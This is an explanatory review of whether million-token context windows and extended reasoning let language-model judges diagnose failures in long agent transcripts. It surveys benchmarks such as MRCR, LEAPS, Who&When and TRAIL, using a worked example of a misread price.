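# Do long-context and reasoning models solve the problem of judging long agent transcripts?

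## Judging long transcripts and the two proposed remedies

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and acting on the results. A transcript, also called a trajectory, trace or log, is the full ordered record of one run, including messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. Each recorded event is a step. Developers use transcripts to find out why a run failed, whether an agent broke a rule, or which of several attempts to keep, but they can no longer read most of them by hand. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) say the largest transcripts contain millions of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes (each roughly four characters of English). They cite a recent intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which investigators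 had to analyse more than 70,000 messages and files from OpenAI's agents. Each pass over the record turned up evidence that earlier passes had missed.

So developers have the transcripts read by a judge, a language model that scores, compares or diagnoses another system's output or conduct. Judges have done worse on long records than on short ones, and two developments might help. One is the growth of the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take in and produce in one call, to a million tokens or more. The other is extended reasoning, which is text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers, often with an adjustable effort setting. Whether either helps depends on what the judge has to decide and on how length makes its judgments worse.

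### What a judge does with a transcript

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic form of judging as ŷ = J(x, C), where J is the judge, x is the thing being judged, C is the context the evaluator supplies (instructions, a scoring guide, a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. In whole-transcript judging, x is the complete transcript in a single prompt, and the evaluator uses the judge's single answer.

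In an invented run of 150 steps, an agent has to order ten monitors for at most $5,000. At step 12 it opens a supplier's page and misreads a price of $1,180 as $118. After comparing delivery times and looking up the office address, it copies $118 into its order sheet at step 96. At step 140 it checks its arithmetic, which is correct but uses the wrong price. At step 150 the supplier tries to charge $11,800 and the payment fails. To explain the failure, a judge has to connect the price on the supplier's page with a payment 138 steps later, without mistaking step 96 or step 140, which also contain the wrong price, for the source of the error.

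Real runs go wrong in much the same way. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning run in which an agent mistook nightly lodging prices for two-night totals at step 73. The mistake persisted through later planning and verification, during which the agent corrected its food and activity budget but not the lodging total.

### Four different tasks

A pass-or-fail judge decides whether the run achieved its goal. For the monitor order, the failed payment is enough to show that it didn't, so the judge could ignore nearly everything before the payment.

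Agents that attempt a task repeatedly often succeed at least once, so a judge that can choose the better of two runs is useful. A perfect judge choosing from every run on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, would reach 98.9%, according to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026). Giving each run its own coarse score achieves only part of this gain, because 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench ended in a tie. Showing the judge both transcripts at once forces a choice but doubles the text it has to read.

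Flagging means detecting whether a certain kind of event happened anywhere in the run. *Wink* (2026), a study of coding agents, used language models as yes-or-no classifiers, one for each category of misbehaviour, and ran them on 10% of daily production traffic, about 8,000 transcripts. A judge can flag an event without explaining what caused it. For example, a judge looking for wrong prices would be right to flag the monitor run even if it had noticed only the copy at step 96. A judge can also detect a fault but misdiagnose it. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw the individual steps detected 257 of 300 faults but gave the wrong type for 74 of the 257.

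Failure attribution, which means naming the first error that caused a run to fail, is much harder. The judge has to return a step number, often with the agent or component responsible, and exact step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which that number matches the human reference label. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Who&When dataset, counts a mistake as decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later actions following from the correction. If several mistakes pass this test, the correct answer is the earliest.

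For LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues define the root differently, as the earliest step that introduces a decisive error which bears on the failure and remains unrepaired at the end. Suppose the agent had also mistyped a postcode at step 5 and fixed it at step 60. A literal reading of the counterfactual rule could select step 5, since a run that went correctly from there on would succeed. The LongRCA rule excludes step 5 because the agent repaired that error.

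Under either rule, the judge must tell a cause from its effects. *FALAT* (2026), a method for failure attribution, sorts suspicious steps into four roles, all of which seem to appear in the monitor run. Step 12 is the root cause. Step 96 is propagation, because it carries the bad price forward. The failed payment is a symptom, and the useless check at step 140 probably counts as contributing, because it let the error through but could not have caused the failure alone. A judge that only looks for something wrong could pick any of these four steps, but only step 12 is correct. Knowing which kinds of mistake are common offers little guidance. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) collected human labels of the first mistake in runs of 20 to 200 steps and found that the most frequent failures were not the ones that caused runs to fail.

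### Three ways in which length can hurt

**The transcript may be too long for the judge's context window.** This can happen even when the judge and agent are the same model, because agents work past their own context limit by compaction, which replaces older context with a summary. The full transcript may therefore be longer than the window they share.

Shortening the transcript can make even pass-or-fail verdicts less accurate. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of computer-use agents that saw only the last five screenshots of a run. On runs of more than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57 and the false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37, because the judges could not confirm from five screenshots that a long task was complete. Showing judges more screenshots may not be enough to fix this, though. When the study varied the number of closing screenshots from one to sixteen, no judge's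 accuracy consistently rose or fell.

**A judge can miss evidence or fail to connect it even when the transcript fits in its context window.** Chroma, a company that makes search databases, tested 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation for its report *Context Rot* and found that they grew less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. Models may overlook things in long inputs, but *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy can also fall when they retrieve everything they need. The researchers took short problems in arithmetic, coding and general knowledge, inserted filler between the facts and the question, and checked separately whether the model could recite both word for word. At 30,000 tokens, within its advertised window of 128,000, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems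 perfectly, as well as it did without the filler, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower.

The losses varied by model and task. With blank space as filler, GPT-4o and Gemini lost nothing on a task of adding up variables, while Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions at the longest setting. All of these models are old now, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. The distinction between finding a fact and using it still holds, and it is the reason for speaking of effective context, the input length up to which a model keeps a stated accuracy on a stated task. A model's effective context therefore differs from task to task.

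Judges of agents can also miss evidence because, as Raj and colleagues observe, they tend to settle early on a plausible diagnosis and leave the rest of a long transcript unexamined. In the monitor run, a judge might find the wrong figure at step 96 and stop there.

**A longer transcript gives a judge more chances to be wrong**, even if it reads every step equally well. If a judge wrongly blames each sound step with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm over n sound steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

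| Chance of blaming a sound step | 20 steps | 150 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 78% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 14% | 39% |

A judge that wrongly flags 1% of sound steps will usually flag at least one sound step in a 150-step run. Over 20 steps, its risk of at least one false alarm is 18%. To keep the same risk over 150 steps, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate per step to about 0.13%. In general, the rate per step has to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the run to keep the overall risk constant.

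This risk depends on how the judge reads the transcript. In the step-by-step method that Zhang and colleagues tried on Who&When, the judge stops at the first step it considers mistaken, so it can be misled only by the sound steps before the true error. The misread monitor price has 11 steps before it, and a judge that wrongly flags 1% of sound steps gets past them all about 90% of the time. The lodging error has 73 steps before it (the numbering starts at zero), and the same judge gets past those about 48% of the time. A judge that reads the whole transcript at once does not rule on each step separately, so the formula is only an analogy in that case. It must still pick one step, though, and a longer run gives it more to choose from. At the average run length, a random guess at the step is right about once in 22 tries on Who&When and once in 156 on LongRCA Bench. These figures are rough because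 short runs raise the chance rate. On the part of Who&When where no run exceeds ten steps, random guessing scores 19.06%.

Both assumptions behind this arithmetic are doubtful. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so a rate measured on one agent does not generally carry over to another. A judge with a 1% rate on short runs might have a 3% rate on long ones, and the table would then understate how many long runs contain a false alarm. Mistakes also probably cluster, because a judge that misunderstands the task will wrongly flag many steps of the same run. Clustering leaves more runs with no false alarms than independence would.

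False alarms matter most where faults are rare. *trajectory-judge* reports results for a looser rule that flagged a run if any of three samples from the judge did. With one fault in every twenty runs, this rule had a false-alarm rate of 2% and lowered precision (the share of flags that are correct) from 0.82 to 0.70. On 8,000 sound transcripts a day, a 2% rate would produce about 160 false flags.

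### Which remedy could remove which harm

A larger context window lets the judge read text that would not otherwise fit. If the whole monitor run fits, nobody has to decide beforehand which parts the judge may see. But a larger window does not by itself reduce missed evidence or false alarms, and it could increase both, because the judge has more text in which to miss evidence and more steps it might wrongly flag.

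To avoid missing evidence or failing to connect it, the judge has to use its context window better, and training or extended reasoning might help it do so. A judge that reasons at length can start from the failed payment, trace the price back through steps 140 and 96 to step 12, and compare the figure there with the one on the supplier's page. Du and colleagues offer some support for this. When they had GPT-4o copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from the copy, its score on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks, rose by up to 4%. Reasoning could also reduce false alarms, since a judge can test a suspicion before committing to it, for instance by considering whether the run would have succeeded if the suspected step had been right. But longer reasoning can also elaborate a diagnosis the judge has already settled on, so the gain has to be measured.

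Neither remedy gives the judge evidence that is missing from the transcript. You et al. stress that files, databases and live web pages may hold facts that never entered it. If the transcript of the monitor run had recorded only that the agent opened a page, and not the page's text, the judge could not have found the true price, however much context or reasoning it had.

The alternative to both remedies is structured reading, meaning any procedure that splits, summarises, searches or revisits a transcript before the judge gives a verdict. Examples include the step-by-step method and binary search, in which the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step remains. A tool-using judge opens and searches the record's files instead of receiving their text in its prompt. Raj and colleagues chose tool-using judges because pasting a massive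 log into the prompt risks exceeding the context window and overloading the judge with information.

### What "solved" would mean

Long context and extended reasoning will have solved the problem if a judge's accuracy on the same kind of item does not fall as transcripts get longer, and if structured reading no longer beats whole-transcript judging.

It is hard to vary length while keeping the same kind of item. Du and colleagues do so by padding a single problem with blank space, but blank space contains no other plausible causes of the failure, whereas the 138 steps after the misread price contain several. Collections of real runs include such steps, but their items vary in more than length. Zhang and colleagues warn that the mix of tasks and workflows in LongRCA Bench changes between length groups, so differences between the groups do not show an independent effect of length. Comparing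 separate benchmarks is even riskier because they divide transcripts into steps differently. The most useful experiment is still largely missing. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* lists a preregistered test of transcript length with live judges as future work.

A flat accuracy curve would not be enough either, since a judge can be equally bad at every length. *trajectory-judge* describes a model with 8 billion parameters that flagged 397 of 400 runs as faulty, including every clean one. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and the share of faults found) was still 0.852, because three quarters of the runs were faulty. Its accuracy might well hold steady from ten steps to a thousand, but it would be unusable because it flags almost every run.

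Comparing structured with whole-transcript reading avoids the problem of unlike items, because both methods can be tested on the same transcript with the same model. If splitting the text raises accuracy, the model was probably not making full use of the whole transcript. However, structured methods tend to make more calls and use more tokens, so the extra computation might explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues say that their own comparisons do not establish an advantage at equal cost. A worse result for structured reading would also be ambiguous, because a summary can leave out evidence the judge needs, such as the $1,180 on the supplier's page.

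## What million-token windows can and cannot do

Google's Gemini 1.5 models offered a million-token window in 2024, when most rivals took far less. Du and colleagues put Llama 3 and Claude 3 at upwards of 100,000 tokens and Gemini at several million. Other developers have since caught up, but the maximum has changed little. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models read long agent records, ran two 2025 models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at a million tokens and xAI's Grok 4.1 at two million. Anthropic's top-tier Opus models reached a million only in February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, according to the trade publication R&D World. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it still published scores only for inputs of up to a million tokens.

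A judge cannot fill the whole window with transcript, because its instructions, reasoning and answer have to fit too. Claude Opus 4.7 can write up to 128,000 tokens in one reply, according to the technology site allthings.how, and reserving all of them would leave 872,000 tokens for everything the judge reads. Token counts also differ between models, because each model family splits text differently. In *LEAPS*, a benchmark of long-context abilities other than recall, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) found that 512,000 tokens by Llama 3's count often came to more than 600,000 for commercial models. At that ratio, a transcript of 900,000 Llama 3 tokens could overflow a commercial model's million-token window. They also prepared million-token inputs but did not run them, because the models needed room to reason.

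### The eight-needle test

Developers mostly back their claims about long windows with a test called MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The evaluator generates a long conversation in which a user asks for one short piece of writing after another, such as a poem about lighthouses, a news item about bread or a riddle about lighthouses. Eight of the requests are identical, for example all asking for a poem about lighthouses, and the eight resulting poems are the "needles". At the end, the evaluator tells the model to reproduce one of them, say the sixth, and to put a random code in front of it. A program scores the reply from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the original poem, and gives 0 if the code is missing. The published percentage is the average of these scores.

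To do well, a model has to find the poems about lighthouses, keep track of their order and avoid confusing them with one another or with the riddle. A model that found all eight and picked one at random would be right 12.5% of the time, and would also earn a little credit for wrong poems that resemble the right one. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use the eight-needle version as their main standard.

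In late 2025, a model could have a million-token window and still do badly on this test once the window was full. R&D World reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.3% at a million tokens, citing Google's November 2025 evaluation card. It also reports 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is not far above a random choice among the eight. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%. A later comparison in allthings.how gives the same model 78.3%.

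The next Opus model, Opus 4.7, lost most of this gain, scoring 32.2% at a million tokens, according to the same comparison, which draws on Anthropic's system card. The drop between the two models was already large at 256,000 tokens, from 91.9% to 59.2%. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 2* gives the same two numbers for that length.

OpenAI's models show a steadier rise. The only figure here for GPT-5.5 is a second-hand 74.0% from CodingFleet, a vendor's blog. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, gives first-hand results for it and for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July 2026.

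| Model | At 256K or a little above | Near one million | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% | R&D World |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 26.3% | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 76–78.3% | R&D World, allthings.how |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 32.2% | allthings.how |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) | OpenAI |

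Small differences between scores from different developers mean little. OpenAI averages over inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens, whereas Google's figure seems to apply only to inputs of a million tokens, which are harder. *Long Context Benchmarks* also warns against direct comparison because OpenAI runs the test at its "xhigh" reasoning setting. For Astra, OpenAI reports the best score at any reasoning effort. It is also unclear which model scored 26.3%, since CodingFleet credits that score to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a different product.

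The comparison between Sol and Astra is the most reliable, since their scores come from one table with the same length bands. Sol fell 8.5 points short of a perfect score in the shorter band and 26.2 points short in the longer one. Astra fell 3.7 points short in the longer band, about a seventh of Sol's shortfall. *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026), a short comment by an independent software developer who had not yet tried the model, suggests that OpenAI may have overcome one of the persistent problems of long context. That seems fair for retrieval, though the scores are OpenAI's own.

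### Following links through the text

Tracing the monitor's price back from the failed payment to the supplier's page takes several lookups, each of which depends on the one before. GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, is closer to this task. The evaluator fills the window with a list of connections between nodes, which have meaningless hexadecimal codes as names. In the easier variant, the model must name a node's parents, meaning every node that points to it. In the harder variant, breadth-first search, the model starts from one node and finds the nodes that node points to, then the nodes those point to, and so on to a given depth.

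Models have mostly scored lower on GraphWalks than on MRCR. CodingFleet lists GPT-5.5 at 58.5% on the GraphWalks parents task and 45.4% on the breadth-first search task at a million tokens, compared with 74.0% on MRCR. It lists Opus 4.6 at 72.0% and about 40% on the same two GraphWalks tasks. Yen and colleagues ran both tests on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using 128,000 tokens and the easier four-needle version of MRCR. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 62.8% on MRCR and 42.7% on GraphWalks, and Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 81.5% and 55.1%. Both models scored above 98% on simpler recall tasks that need only one lookup.

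Opus 4.7 is an exception to this pattern. Mowshowitz reports that on inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, it scored 58.6% on breadth-first search and about 76% on finding parent nodes. It followed links through very long inputs better than it reproduced the sixth poem in MRCR, so a general loss of long-context ability can't explain its collapse on that test.

Part of the explanation may be that MRCR also tests whether a model follows the answer format. In the runs by Yen and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored between 93% and 99% on simpler recall tasks but 0.0% on MRCR at every length, including 8,000 tokens. It probably failed to reply in the required format or ran out of room to reply. It is unclear whether anything similar happened to Opus 4.7. A developer who picks a judge by its MRCR score alone could reject a model that reads transcripts well or accept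 one that reads them poorly.

### What a retrieval question gives away

An MRCR question specifies exactly what to find, such as the sixth poem about lighthouses. The monitor run would be equally easy only if the evaluator asked what price the supplier's page showed at step 12. Astra would very likely answer $1,180. But a judge that knew to ask that question would already have finished most of the diagnosis.

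In failure attribution the judge gets no such description. When the agent first writes down $118, nothing marks it as a mistake, and it looks like the other prices the agent noted while comparing suppliers. The judge has to suspect that number among hundreds of unremarkable details and check it against its source. The answer to an MRCR question also appears word for word in the input, whereas the judge has to infer that step 12 caused the failure because no passage of the transcript states it.

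Good retrieval still helps a judge check its suspicions. A model like Astra should be able to go back to any part of a million-token transcript and see whether the evidence supports a suspicion. But forming the right suspicion depends on other abilities, some of which decline much faster as transcripts get longer.

### Keeping track of what changed

Some facts a judge needs depend on everything that happened after a given step. Under the rule that excludes repaired errors, for example, a mistyped postcode counts only if the agent never fixes it, so the judge must know what the order form contained at the end of the run. Yen and colleagues call this kind of task state tracking. A record starts in a state q₀, a series of changes m₁, m₂, …, m_T modifies it, and the model must work out the final state q_T.

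Half of the twelve tasks in *LEAPS* test state tracking. The simplest, Cups, is a written version of the shell game with 100 tables, each holding five cups and three balls. The input lists a series of swaps, each between two cups at a random table, and the model must finally say where the three balls on one table ended up. Random guessing would place about one ball in five correctly. In Coins, the changes also include adding coins to piles and removing them. In Orderbook, ten simulated traders place and cancel orders, and the model must calculate how many shares a new order would trade and at what average price.

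Three further tasks look more like an agent's work. In the first, the model sees a history of commands from several parallel projects to train models and must supply the next valid command for one of them. In the second, it sees program files followed by a long series of real edits and must write out a few lines as they stand after the last edit. For the third, Yen and colleagues swapped two consecutive edits that conflict when applied in the wrong order, and the model must find the pair. This last task is the closest *LEAPS* comes to failure attribution, although the model has the advantage of being told what kind of fault to look for.

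The other six tasks test pattern learning, such as predicting a chess player's next move from a long history of that player's games. A judge might need this skill to notice when an agent departs from its usual behavior. A longer context should help with these tasks because it supplies more examples.

Yen and colleagues tested five commercial models at 512,000 tokens: GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All five were almost perfect at recall, but on Cups, Coins and Orderbook they often did no better than a naive strategy, and sometimes did worse. For Coins, the naive strategy is to repeat each pile's starting number of coins. This was true even of Sol, which scores 91.5% on the eight-needle test at a similar length.

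The decline begins well before 512,000 tokens. The next table shows average state-tracking results across all lengths up to 128,000 tokens, in standard deviations from the mean of all 30 models in the study. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of each model's lead over the naive strategies disappeared between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

| | 8K tokens | 128K tokens | Lead lost |
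|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.09 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 58% |
| Naive strategies | −0.16 | −0.40 | |

The five models scored almost the same at 8,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of a million-token window, their scores differed more, and the weakest model had lost more than half its lead over the naive strategies. This estimate is rough because one of the six tasks has no naive strategy. Scores on pattern learning held up better, and Terra's rose from 0.68 to 0.93. Some open-weight models lost up to 80% of their score on *LEAPS* over the same range.

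State tracking is fragile because small error rates compound over a long run, as they do with false alarms. If any error makes the final state wrong, a model that applies each change correctly 99.5% of the time would have the correct state about 61% of the time after 100 changes, and less than 1% of the time after 1,000. These figures overstate the danger, because real errors can cancel out or affect things nobody asks about.

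Longer inputs make the tasks in *LEAPS* harder in two ways, by adding more text and more changes. *LEAPS* cannot separate the two effects, but this hardly matters for a judge, because long transcripts also have more of both.

Other features of the design make it a less direct guide to judging. The evaluators told the models not to track state with code. A judge allowed to write scripts could follow 10,000 cup swaps without error, though few transcripts are regular enough to parse so easily. Each commercial model answered only 50 questions per task, so a score near 50% on a right-or-wrong task has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The models ran at medium reasoning effort, although raising the reasoning budget beyond 16,000 tokens did not help the open-weight models.

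Yen and colleagues also listed the market events in Orderbook from newest to oldest. The scores of the models they tried mostly changed by less than three points, with one exception on shorter inputs. The researchers take this as a sign that models do not necessarily work through the events in order. If a judge looking for the first appearance of a wrong price reads a transcript the same way, it might register the price at steps 12, 96 and 140 without establishing which of these came first.

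### Combining evidence from distant steps

The inputs of Fang and colleagues resemble transcripts more closely, since each records an agent trying to identify a hidden Pokémon over many rounds. In each round, the agent queries a search tool, receives a list of candidates and makes a guess. It then learns which attributes of the guess were right and whether each number was too high or too low. Fang and colleagues used a rule-based program as the agent and gave it memory lapses so that it would not finish too quickly. They cut the records to lengths between 32,000 and 4 million tokens and asked 800 questions at each length.

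GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got much worse at reading these records beyond 256,000 tokens, and at a million tokens their average scores were below 30 and 40 out of 100, respectively. Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 even at two million, so decline at a given length was not inevitable, even for 2025 models. The test included no models released in 2026, which would presumably score higher.

The more lasting result concerns how much text a model needs to answer a question. Fang and colleagues calculated, from the record alone, how many tokens a reader must go through to find and combine the evidence for each question. To vary this number, they asked some questions about the game's feedback and others about the search tool's output. They also had the tool return either a short list of matches, which led to hundreds of brief rounds, or full lists for every attribute, which led to fewer, denser rounds.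 All records in the following comparison are 128,000 tokens long.

| Question about | Tool output | Tokens needed | GPT-4.1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game feedback | Full lists | 536 | 68.2% |
| Game feedback | Short lists | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Tool output | Short lists | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Tool output | Full lists | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy fell by more than 40 points although the length of the record did not change. If the same holds for judges, they should still get a pass-or-fail verdict right on a very long transcript when it rests on the last step, but they may fail at attribution, which requires combining distant steps, even on a transcript of moderate length. The comparison is only suggestive because it has four data points from one model, and the questions differ in kind as well as in how much text they require. Most question types also have about 25 examples or fewer per length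 in each version of the test.

Models also did better with familiar material. Fang and colleagues made a second version in which arbitrary codes replaced every name and attribute. The hardest questions ask the model to combine all the constraints and identify the hidden target. On shorter records, GPT-4.1 got 30 to 40% of these right with real Pokémon, while nearly every model fell close to zero with the codes. The models apparently relied on what they already knew about Pokémon. A judge may get similar help when an agent uses well-known websites and programs, and lose it when the transcript is full of a company's internal identifiers.

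Fang and colleagues also report a finding that favours large windows. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, did better at most lengths when it read the full record than when it used memory systems that summarise or index the record and pass on only selected parts. The researchers attribute this to the puzzle's structure, in which every past constraint is a premise and losing any one can ruin the deduction. They also used each system's default settings, with only five retrieved passages per question, so better-designed structured reading might have done better. Still, a developer who splits or summarises a transcript because the window seems unreliable can end up with a worse judge.

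### Length without distraction

The difficulty of these tasks may not fully explain the failures, and a judge might still struggle if its attention went straight to the right steps. The strongest evidence for this comes from experiments in which Du and colleagues went beyond padding a problem with blank space. In one, they masked all the filler between the facts and the question so that the model could not attend to it, which left the original short problem with a gap in the middle. With a gap of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B still lost 50 points on adding up variables and 21.1 points on multiple-choice questions. Mistral 7B, the other model tested, lost between 7.9 and 34 points depending on the task.

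In another experiment, Du and colleagues put blank space before the facts and kept them right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, so neither distracting text nor distance between the evidence and the question fully explains the loss. They connect it with a training bias, since models are trained on some input positions more often than others.

Shortening the input recovered much of the lost accuracy. When Mistral copied out the evidence and answered from the copy, its accuracy on school mathematics at about 26,000 tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained only a little from the same method. A judge could likewise extract the steps that matter and reason about them in a fresh prompt. This works only if the model can tell which passages matter, which is easy with a single marked problem but much harder with an unexplained failure.

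Llama and Mistral are small, old models, and the performance of the commercial models in the study generally fell less. Du and colleagues did not check whether the commercial models could recite the facts, because these models sometimes refused to recite them on long inputs. Some of Claude 3.5's large losses on multiple-choice questions may therefore come from failures to retrieve the facts. Even so, Astra's retrieval score of 96.3% does not measure how well it reasons about what it finds.

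### From reading to judging

All of these experiments test how a model reads rather than how well it judges an agent. A May 2026 study of long-transcript classification found that three frontier models missed the conduct they were supposed to flag 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of ordinary activity, and that more reasoning usually helped but did not close the gap. Astra came out four months later, and its retrieval scores are a reason to expect fewer misses. But OpenAI's announcement lists only the two MRCR results under long context, and the newest OpenAI model in *LEAPS* is GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's advantage over Sol in state tracking, or in judging agents, could be much smaller than its advantage in retrieval.

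Using the whole window is also expensive. At OpenAI's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, Astra costs about $10 to read a million-token transcript once, not counting the reasoning and verdict it writes. Getting three independent verdicts on one run would cost about $30 for input, less any discount for text that OpenAI has cached from an earlier call.

A long session in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can outgrow a single context window. When the window fills up, Astra can keep notes that carry over to the next one, and it can search earlier windows for requirements or test results missing from its notes. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental option because repeated compaction can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed. A judge of such a session would need those details too, and might have to look for them across several windows.

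## The 2025 baselines: Who&When and TRAIL

Two benchmarks released in May 2025 were the first to measure how well language models diagnose errors in agents' transcripts. In Who&When, the judge reads a failed run and names the step that caused the failure. In TRAIL, it reads a run and lists every error in it. Judges in 2025 did badly on both, especially on long transcripts. Newer judges do much better on Who&When's short logs, but they have not clearly beaten the best 2025 score on TRAIL's long ones.

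### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 logs in which a team of agents failed to answer a question from GAIA or AssistantBench, two sets of questions that require web searches and other tools. Of these logs, 126 come from a program that assembles a new team of GPT-4o agents for each question, and none of them is longer than ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

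Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels, and the three discussed these cases until they agreed.

GPT-4o then judged the logs in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by going through it step by step until it found a mistake, and by binary search. Zhang and colleagues tried each method with and without telling the judge the correct answer to the agents' question. The table shows how often GPT-4o named the exact step where the mistake occurred.

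| Method | Short logs, answer given | Short logs, no answer | Magentic-One, answer given | Magentic-One, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

Without the task's correct answer, no method beat random guessing at finding the faulty step in the short logs. On the Magentic-One logs, each method found the step in two to five of the 58 logs. In all four columns, reading the whole log at once was the worst way to find the step but the best way to find the responsible agent, with 51% to 55% accuracy.

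Zhang and colleagues suggest that judging an agent takes evidence from the whole log, whereas a single step is hard to find in a long context. The second claim fits the short logs poorly, since their median length is only 2,400 tokens, according to Raj and colleagues. GPT-4o may instead have tended to pick the wrong kind of step, such as the one where the failure became visible, which would also explain why it did worse than chance.

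Zhang and colleagues sorted the Magentic-One logs into five levels by length, from 5–17 steps up to 93–130. Accuracy fell with length for all three methods and was close to zero for the longest logs. This evidence is weak because, if the levels are about equal in size, each has only a dozen logs, and a judge with a true accuracy of 10% would miss all twelve about 28% of the time. A random guess is also less likely to be right in a longer log.

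A larger context window would have made little difference to these results, because reading a whole Magentic-One log at once took about 17,000 tokens on average and GPT-4o's window holds 128,000.

When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, its answer was within five steps of the labeled step in 43% of the Magentic-One logs, compared with 34% for the step-by-step method. A random guess in a 50-step log comes that close about a fifth of the time. For a developer who can read ten steps around the judge's answer, the whole-log method was more useful than its score for finding the exact step suggests.

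Combining two methods was the most accurate way to find the exact step where the error occurred. The judge first read the whole log to identify the agent at fault, then went through that agent's steps one at a time. This raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs to 12.3%, from 4.4% for whole-log reading alone, but used almost nine times as many tokens.

### TRAIL

In *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues at Patronus AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, gave judges a broader task. They gathered 148 traces. In 117, a web research system answers GAIA questions, and in the other 31, a coding agent tries to fix bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. They gave the coding agent extra constraints, such as a limit on output length, to provoke more mistakes.

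The traces use a standard logging format that records each operation, such as a model call or a tool call, as a "span". Four annotators marked 841 errors, nearly six per trace, and assigned each to one of about twenty categories. In one case, which they labelled a tool selection error, an agent said it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the request. An error did not have to cause a failure to be marked, and many are minor. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the total.

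The strictest of TRAIL's measures, joint accuracy, requires the right place and the right category together. For one trace it is

J = |P ∩ G| / |G|,

where G is the set of annotated errors, each written as a pair of span and category, and P is the set of pairs the judge reports. The final score is the average of J over all traces.

In the monitor run from the first section, TRAIL's annotators would probably mark step 12 as "tool output misinterpretation", because the agent misread the price on the supplier's page. A judge would get no credit for calling step 12 a hallucination or for reporting a misinterpretation at step 96. Incorrect extra reports don't lower the score, so a judge that finds two of a trace's five annotated errors scores 40% whether it lists three errors or thirty.

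Later papers do not all define the measure this way. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) also uses the share of annotated pairs that the judge recovers. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) instead describes it as the share of the judge's reported errors that match an annotation. A judge that reports ten errors, including two of the five annotated ones, would score 40% by the first definition and 20% by the second, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

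Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the eight models that Deshpande and colleagues tested, scoring 18.3% on the GAIA traces and 5.0% on the coding traces. They put its combined score at 11%. The coding traces, which average 617,000 tokens, were too long for OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other four models could process them but scored zero. The longest GAIA trace has 7.5 million tokens, so even a million-token window was too small for some traces.

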